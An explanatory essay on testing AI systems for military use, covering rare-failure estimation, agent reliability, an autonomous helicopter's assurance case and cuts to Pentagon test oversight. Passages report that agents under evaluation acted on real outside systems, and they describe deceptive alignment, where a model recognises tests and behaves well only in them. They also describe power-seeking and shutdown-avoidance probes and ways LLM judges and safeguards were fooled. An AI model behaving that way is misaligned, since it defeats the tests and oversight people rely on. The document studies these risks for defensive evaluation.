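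Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to estimate its probability. A third method can estimate the probability even if the token never appears. It records the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is not guaranteed by their being uncorrelated.

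The search methods gave better estimates. Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search are promising, because finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. Their example is a model that turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs are effectively random.

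The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score the errors. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The researchers in the earlier comparison therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite at zero, and found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method, a form of subset simulation on the activations,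 was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did best when they penalised errors in both directions about equally, and the recombination method did best when they penalised underestimates heavily. An army checking a fatal risk against a threshold would have reason to penalise underestimates heavily.

A single token is an unrealistic failure to test for, since a developer could simply block it. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response of any length to a given query. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often, then use this version for importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This comparison is rough for the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only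 about once in 10,000 plain responses. The estimate may also be too low if the unsafe version hardly ever produces some kinds of harm that the original can produce.

Other work from 2026 avoids building an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds methods for studying what rare outputs have in common, which a developer needs to know to prevent them.

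### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

These methods estimate the risk of a particular query or a fully specified set of inputs. A developer also needs to know how bad the worst query will be among millions of untested ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a much smaller test.

They start with each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives a useful number even if every response in the test was harmless. They convert each probability *p* to a score,

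*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* falls along a straight line at the high end. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln *p* by the same factor.

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows, and the line gives the rest.

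| Queries | Elicitation probability that about one of them reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Here the factor is one half, so the exponent falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The worst query in the test would almost always get a refusal, but the worst of a million queries would succeed about a third of the time. The forecast is also sensitive to the test results. If the second row had been 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10.

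Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using four of Anthropic's models, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from a separate sample of 100 to 1,000. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is much quicker than sampling and judging whole responses.

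| Result | Extended line | Bell curve fitted to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst query's probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is accurate.

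In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different background instructions. The method's predictions of the worst probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act.

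Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They also studied deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase, and no one has tested whether the linear trend holds that far.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail even when it extrapolates much less far. They used real users' messages that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60.

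One reason is that a test can easily miss a rare kind of query. If a kind makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, but a million real queries will contain about 100. If those queries are far more dangerous than the rest, a line fitted to the rest does not reflect their risk. The tail may also curve. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error tends to make the forecast too high with the usual settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation for all eleven forecasts being too low.

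One proposal is to train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line used for the forecast. This training divided the squared forecast error by about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. On the toxic messages, it typically divided the squared error by 3.3, so the error itself was a little more than half as large as before. The idea is promising, but once developers have trained a model to fit a forecast, testers need to check the forecast on kinds of query that the training left out.

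### Small errors over a long task

An *agent* uses a language model in a loop, with tools and memory, to pursue a goal over many steps. A chatbot's user can read a response before acting on it, but an agent may act on each result before anyone has seen it. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
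|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Suppose the army uses a language-model agent to schedule its helicopter fleet's deliveries. For each delivery, the agent takes 20 steps to read an outpost's request, check the stock, weather and available aircraft, and book a flight. At one error per 1,000 steps, about 2% of deliveries would go wrong, or 200 of the fleet's 10,000 a year. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems would not cover this agent because it currently excludes generative AI.

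The formula can underestimate an agent's chance of success. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1% per step has the same effect as a rate of 0.1%. Errors can also cluster. If one task in ten is hard and has a 10% error rate per step, while the others have none, the average is still 1%. But about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed, instead of the 37% the formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. If the agent misreads the outpost's name in the first step, it may carry out the other 19 steps perfectly for the wrong outpost.

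A team should therefore measure success on whole tasks, but an average success rate is not enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These four properties could mean the following for the scheduling agent.

| Property | What the team could measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent books the same flight when it handles the same request again |
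| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when the request is reworded or the weather service is down |
| Predictability | Whether about 90% of the bookings in which it reports 90% confidence are correct |
| Safety | Whether its failures delay a delivery or send an aircraft into danger |

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If the team runs each task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second on only about 33%. The army can learn which tasks the first agent gets wrong and give them to a person. The second agent could fail on any task, so the army can't do the same, though running a task several times and comparing the answers may help.

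### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Agents also undermine some of the reasoning that lets testers apply their results to real use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices, in four groups.

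| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | Invent a plan that fits no listed class |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources during the task |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Gain new tools or helper agents in service |
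| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Carry memories and early errors forward |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Change its behaviour as its memory grows, with no new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Change its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Pass loosely worded messages to other agents, which may misread them |
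| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | Act faster than the operator can check |

One scenario in Richard and colleagues involves command and control, the work of directing military forces. An agent tracks units across a region and recommends how to reassign them. All four groups of assumptions can fail in this one system.

They illustrate specifiability by comparing two recommendations. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action, which leaves the force exposed. A tester who treats both as "reassign one unit" and samples only the first would learn nothing about the second.

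The army cannot list every recommendation the agent might make, but it can test a narrower claim. It could restrict the agent to supply and maintenance units in one region and have ordinary software block any order that moves a screening unit without a commander's approval. Testers can check that rule thoroughly because it does not depend on how the agent reached its recommendation. Recommendations that pass the rule may still be bad, and most of what a commander wants is too vague to write as a rule.

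Testers can also examine the agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of steps that led to a recommendation. An agent might recommend the right unit after consulting last week's map and still pass a test that checked only the final answer. Reading thousands of trajectories takes people too long, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

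Stability fails if the agent remembers past work. Suppose it once inferred from a late report that a unit was short of fuel, and saved the inference as a fact. A month later, it still avoids using that unit. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the agent's memory before every task would make its behaviour more repeatable, but it needs to remember the situation to do its job.

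The narrower claim is that the agent's behaviour varies by no more than a stated amount under stated conditions. A team could run one scenario 100 times with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent recommends the same unit in 92 of those runs, but in only 80 of 100 runs three months later with the memory it has built up since, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors and probably not due to chance. The team can then compare the fielded agent with a frozen copy of the tested version. This detects a change but doesn't show whether the change is bad. The agent may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misunderstanding the commander's intent, and Richard and colleagues found no established test that distinguishes the two. Because the agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, its test results need an expiry date even if no one updates the agent.

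Composability matters if the agent delegates. In another of their scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan can be sound on its own, but the three may be based on different positions for the same unit, and the contradiction appears only when somebody combines them. Combining models can also make them less safe. In an experiment they cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by using them together.

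A team can support a claim about one fixed group of agents by testing the whole group, planting errors in the messages between agents and tracing how far each error spreads. The team should repeat the test whenever an agent joins or leaves, but the effect of a change may be too small to measure. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than ordinary variation between runs.

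Richard and colleagues describe how supervision fails but do not settle what testing could show about it. An officer who receives 60 recommendations an hour has a minute for each, and approval soon becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. A low rejection rate could mean that the agent's recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them, so a tester could plant some bad recommendations and count how many the officer catches.

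Their analysis is limited because they tested no agents and inferred the weaknesses from published descriptions of testing methods and agents. Militaries may have better, secret methods. Some of the assumptions were also weak before agents arrived, since the helicopter's landing-site model already behaves unpredictably between test points. But that model does not choose its own sources, store information about earlier landings or assign tasks to other models. Passing many tests therefore supports a much narrower conclusion about a system that does all three than about the helicopter.

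### When the test itself is dangerous

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being evaluated had acted on real outside systems. A test of an agent therefore needs its own risk assessment, as a test flight does. The military's safety standard already requires someone to accept a known risk before a test exposes people to it.

Testing can carry more risk than ordinary use because testers try to provoke failures. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, but in one of every 100 runs when testers search for this failure. A test of 10,000 runs would then produce about 100 violations, compared with 0.1 in the same number of ordinary tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly argue that importance sampling, which deliberately causes many failures, may be dangerous if those failures are severe. They prefer forecasting partly because it can use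 data from near-failures. Forecasts may be less accurate, but testers may have to accept this when failures are too dangerous to provoke.

For the scheduling agent, the assessment would begin with which systems it could reach. If the test system is connected to the real booking system, a mistaken order could send an aircraft into a dust storm. The team could use a copy that cannot send orders, and check before the first run that the separation works. Somebody outside the test team should be able to stop the run. The people whose systems might be affected also have an interest in the decision, and unlike the soldiers at the outpost, they may not know that a test is happening.

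Isolating the test makes it safer but less realistic. A copy with invented outposts, no other users and no consequences is easier to recognise as a test.

### Models that recognise a test

Wu and Hilton describe the worst case, known as *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. They raise this as a possibility and do not report finding such a model. If a model did the same in tests, it would undermine every calculation that treats test results as a sample of real behaviour.

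The more often an agent recognises tests and behaves unusually well in them, the less evidence they provide about its behaviour in real use. Under the rule of three, 3,000 tasks without a violation put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.1%. If the agent recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved unusually well in those, only the other 300 would show how it behaves in real use, and the limit would rise to 1%. If it recognised every test, running more would not give a limit. The team cannot tell from the 3,000 clean results how many tests the agent recognised.

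A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as people often know they are sitting an exam and still show what they can do. It might also take more risks in a test if it treats the people and systems involved as imaginary. Test recognition weakens evidence about a model's intentions more than evidence about its skills. A model can pass a test of its intentions by pretending to be safe, but it cannot solve a problem that is beyond its ability, so success on a task is still good evidence of skill.

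The team can partly measure whether the agent can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them. It could mix test tasks with records of real ones and ask people, or another model, to sort them. If the sorting is 95% accurate, the agent can probably tell the difference too. The team could also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented place names. If the agent exceeds its authority in 2 of 1,000 tasks with the signs and 20 of 1,000 without them, the first figure is a poor guide to real use. Equal rates would be reassuring, but the agent may be responding to a clue that the team missed and left in both versions.

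Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action across a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in real use. The model might recognise most of these inputs as tests, but some would be identical to real ones. Testers would have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. This is still a proposal, because their experiments covered only single tokens from models with at most four layers, while an agent's catastrophic action could take hundreds of steps.

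## Deciding to field a system and checking it in use

The helicopter's team finishes testing with results in different units, from flights past dummies, simulated landings, camera counts of people on landing sites and trials of a backup. One official has to decide from these results whether the fleet may fly. Engineers connect such evidence to a decision with an *assurance case*, which Richard and colleagues define as a claim about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why test evidence supports a claim about real use.

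The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. If the army claims that the helicopter is safe in snow and attaches records of the contractor's 2,000 landings at a desert airfield, the file will look complete to anyone who doesn't ask how the landings support the claim.

Kapusta and colleagues start every case from the same top claim, that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They want one case to cover safety, security and performance, because a system can pass separate reviews and still have a danger that none of them covers. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanics. Neither group notices that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding it deceptive sensor data.

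### A short case for the helicopter

The top claim about the helicopter is that it strikes fewer than one person per million landings. Suppose the army has added a thermal camera and a simple monitor that forces a climb when the camera detects a person. To test this fallback, the team installed a faulty landing-site model that rates every site as empty, then simulated 300 approaches to a dummy. The strike rates in the second and third rows are for the normal model without the monitor.

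| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is on the site in 1 landing per 1,000 | Cameras recorded people in 10 of 10,000 crewed landings | Soldiers may behave differently when there is no pilot |
| In clear air, the aircraft strikes 1 in 5,000 of them | Simulation estimate; no strikes in 3,000 staged simulated trials or 60 flights past dummies | The estimate and the staged trials come from the same simulator |
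| In dust or snow, it strikes 1 in 100 | Simulation estimate; no strikes in 40 flights past dummies | The simulator makes people in dust or snow too easy to see |
| The monitor prevents many of these strikes | It stopped 285 of the 300 approaches | Only 15 of the 300 were in dust or snow |
| Hazards nobody listed add at most 0.4 strikes per million landings | The tests covered the effects of 34 of 40 past surprises from other aircraft | This aircraft has no record in service |

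The argument combines the first four rows separately for each kind of weather. The monitor stopped 279 of 285 approaches in clear air, but only 6 of 15 in dust or snow. With dust or snow on 5% of landings, clear air contributes about 0.004 remaining strikes per million landings overall, and dust or snow contributes about 0.3.

The last row is separate because no test result can be extended to cover it. Its 0.4 is an allowance the army sets aside from its threshold, not a measurement. At the rate of new surprises in the earlier Good-Turing example, the allowance is enough only if no more than one in 1,000 of those surprises leads to a strike. With the allowance, the best estimate for the whole case is 0.7 strikes per million.

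### Where the case is weakest

The estimate for listed hazards is 0.7 strikes per million without the monitor and 0.3 with it. Multiplying 0.7 by the monitor's 5% failure rate in trials gives only 0.03. The correct figure is almost nine times higher because the monitor and the model tend to fail in the same weather. Multiplication works only if the monitor's failure rate is measured on cases where the model has already failed. Separating the results by weather may not be enough either, since a soldier under a foil blanket could be hard for both cameras to detect. The team should therefore also test the monitor on the dummies that the normal model missed.

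Averaging is worse, because good evidence about clear air does not protect a soldier in a snowstorm. If the team scored its five rows at 95, 95, 60, 95 and 30 out of 100, the average would still be a respectable 75. Counting how many results agree can mislead too. The 3,000 staged trials agree with the simulation estimate for clear air, but both are wrong if the simulator draws people too clearly.

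Among the listed hazards, the evidence is weakest for dust and snow. The 40 real flights without a strike cannot rule out a strike rate of 7% in those conditions, which would mean 3.5 strikes per million landings without the monitor and about 2 with it. The operational profile is also uncertain. If dust or snow affects 15% of landings and people are on the site in 1.7 of every 1,000 landings, the estimate for listed hazards rises from 0.3 to 1.5 strikes per million landings. Adding the allowance brings it to 1.9, almost twice the threshold.

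### What to do when the evidence falls short

The army has six choices, and it can combine several of them.

| Choice | Helicopter example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the system | Keep supplying the outposts by truck | Soldiers keep dying on the mined road |
| Redesign it | Add a radar that can detect people through dust | The team must repeat much of its testing |
| Narrow the envelope | Land only in clear air | Outposts get nothing by air during a storm |
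| Add safeguards | Fence the landing sites | Somebody may leave a gate open |
| Field in stages | Start with two aircraft and 1,000 landings a year | The risk per landing stays the same |
| Accept the residual risk | Use all 20 aircraft in all weather | Nothing about the aircraft improves |

Narrowing the envelope would help most here, because nearly all the estimated strikes happen in dust or snow. In clear air, the model alone strikes about 0.2 people per million landings, or 0.6 with the allowance. If we set aside the simulation estimate and use only the strike rate from the staged trials, at most one person in 1,000, the total stays within the threshold as long as the monitor stops at least 40% of the remaining strikes. The monitor stopped 98% in clear air, so the claim would hold even if it did much worse with people who are hard to detect. A margin this wide is more convincing than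 a precise product of uncertain numbers, although it still relies on the camera count and the allowance. The rule would also have to exclude dry, loose ground, because a helicopter's rotors can raise dust on a clear day.

Starting with two aircraft would also limit the harm if the case is wrong, so a sensible plan might be to fly them in clear air for a year while the designers work on the radar.

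### The tester's finding and the authority's decision

Richard and colleagues separate evaluation from the *determination* to field. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes the determination, weighing the evaluators' judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. The helicopter's testers might report that the evidence supports the claim in clear air but not in dust or snow. The authority must then decide whether the outposts need water badly enough to fly anyway. If it decides to fly, it has to sign for the risk as its own decision, and cannot tell the soldiers that the testers found the aircraft safe in a storm.

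Testers can still affect who makes the decision through the risk estimates they report. Counted per landing, a fatal risk of 0.7 per million is Medium under the military's matrix, while 1.9 per million is Serious and needs a more senior signature. A report that gave only the best estimate would keep the decision at the lower level. Program executive officers accepted Serious risks under the 2013 rules, but Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Kapusta and colleagues leave roles and risk limits to each organisation, so a programme should name its authority in the case before it needs the signature.

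### What to monitor once the aircraft is flying

The army cannot monitor safety by waiting for accidents. Even if the true rate rose to ten times the threshold, the full fleet would have a 90% chance of going a year without striking anyone.

Near misses are more frequent than strikes. Suppose the tests suggest that the aircraft comes within 10 metres of a person about 100 times for every strike. A fleet exactly at the threshold would then have about one near miss a year, and a fleet at ten times the threshold about ten. If the army withdraws the aircraft after five near misses in a year, it has a 0.4% chance of withdrawing the fleet at the threshold and a 97% chance of withdrawing the worse one. With only two aircraft, the numbers would be too small for such a rule, and the army should investigate every near miss. Part of the count has to come from cameras at the outposts, because the aircraft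 cannot log people it never detected. The count also gives no warning of failures that don't produce near misses.

*Data drift*, a change in the inputs that a model receives, can show up within weeks. On the moderate setting, the helicopter needlessly aborts about 8% of first approaches to empty sites, or 66 of 830 in a month. If that rose to 11%, the army would see about 91, more than chance would normally produce. The cause might be scratched lenses or a new kind of crate. The army should also set a trigger for new kinds of event. If it expects one new kind per quarter, based on its log, and five appear, the surroundings have probably changed and the old tests no longer represent them.

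The Department of Defense requires programmes to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. In its manual on AI-enabled systems, it also tells test organisations to support timely detection of drift, automatic alerts, and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version is not always safer, because its training data may not have included the new crates either. Kapusta and colleagues would reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever somebody identifies a possible risk the case did not cover.

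### Evidence with an expiry condition and an owner

Some uncertainty will remain that no available test can reduce. Richard and colleagues propose to manage it by defining when evidence expires and assigning somebody to own it, so that the decision to field the system stays under review. They developed the idea for AI agents in military command, but it suits the helicopter too.

| Evidence | Expires when | Owner |
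|---|---|---|
| Camera count of people on sites | A year passes or unloading routines change | Commander of the supply unit |
| Staged trials and simulation estimates | The contractor retrains the model | Head of the test team |
| Trials of the thermal monitor | Anyone changes the camera or the monitor's software | Head of the test team |
| Allowance for unlisted hazards | Five new kinds of event appear in a quarter | Programme manager |

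An expiry condition is useful only if something happens when it is met. The army could rule that the fleet stops flying, or returns to a smaller operating envelope, unless the owner renews the evidence. Otherwise the owner will be tempted to extend the date, particularly if renewal costs money and the aircraft has had few problems that year.

Civil aviation has long worked this way. Critical rotating parts in jet engines have a maximum number of flights, after which an airline must replace them even if they look sound. The company holding an aircraft's design approval must report certain failures to the regulator, which can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. Flight limits suit metal parts because fatigue builds up with use. A learned model does not wear out, but the evidence supporting its use can become outdated in a week if the outposts adopt a new marking foam, so its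 expiry conditions must include events as well as dates.

Even this system can react too slowly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had airlines give pilots new instructions but let the plane keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had the reports, the analysis and the power to act, but judged that the instructions would control the risk until Boeing changed the software. The army would do well to decide, before its outposts depend on the helicopter, what it will do after a first strike.

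### Whether the test institutions can do this work

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) concluded that the Pentagon's current practice of tying tests to programme milestones will not work for AI systems that keep changing. The report compared systems that change at three speeds. A model that recognises tanks needs few updates, so people can test each one. A system for countering roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, which calls for automated tests that people review. An electronic warfare system that adapts during a battle leaves no time for either kind of testing, so testers have to check the limits on its inputs and outputs beforehand.

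The board doubted that the department was equipped for this. Test organisations had trouble hiring and keeping staff, and test ranges had about $6.5 billion of unfunded construction projects. At the recent rate of about $100 million a year, clearing that backlog would take 65 years. The board advised against merging the offices that oversee developmental and operational testing, because it expected little gain in speed and a loss of independence.

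CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) makes more practical proposals. Contracts would disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI", and the department would supply common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each build their own. The paper also suggests that test safety rules, which assume a crew on board, could change for uncrewed machines. The helicopter's team could then risk an aircraft in a steep landing that no commander would order a pilot to try, provided nobody was nearby.

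In May 2025 the department instead cut DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's memorandum, says that an internal review found redundant, non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed delivery of the best systems to troops. Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year. In November he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, delay also leads to deaths, as with the trucks on the mined road.

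The order cut the office from 126 civilian posts to 30, though Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 were filled. Military Times (2025), which counted 94 staff including military personnel, reported a smaller cut of just over half. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to about four.

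GAO found in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, or programmes outside their expertise, which made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. One of the two directorates it closed had handled emerging technologies, which may slow the extension of the AI manual to generative models. In a case like the helicopter's, an overstretched official can still confirm that every row has evidence attached, but may not notice that the monitor had only 15 trials in dust or snow.

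These warnings come from people whose workload has grown, and Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected problem. That is weak reassurance, since an office with fewer experts is also less likely to detect one. The savings are real if the lost work was redundant, but the memorandum's assertion does not show that it was, and by May 2026 the office had still not sent Congress a required report on the effects. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including on involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

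Congress has pushed back mainly through funding and letters. A news report carried by ArcaMax says House and Senate negotiators proposed $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. In August 2026 the dispute turned to whether test reports should stay public. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that DOT&E had taken its public reports offline, including some that had been available for years. A defence official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the law requires an unclassified version of any classified report.

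The department is reasonably concerned that an enemy who read that the helicopter often misses people in dust could exploit that weakness. But a classified report with an unclassified version already addresses this, because the public version can state that the aircraft failed a safety test without describing the conditions. If nothing is public, people who live beside an outpost cannot find out that an official has accepted a risk on their behalf.

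GAO also asked whether the department needs its own repository of digital test data. A contractor manages the current one, and a work stoppage on a support contract in 2025 disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Monitoring depends on these records because no one can tell whether five near misses in a year are unusual without knowing how many the army expected from the tests.
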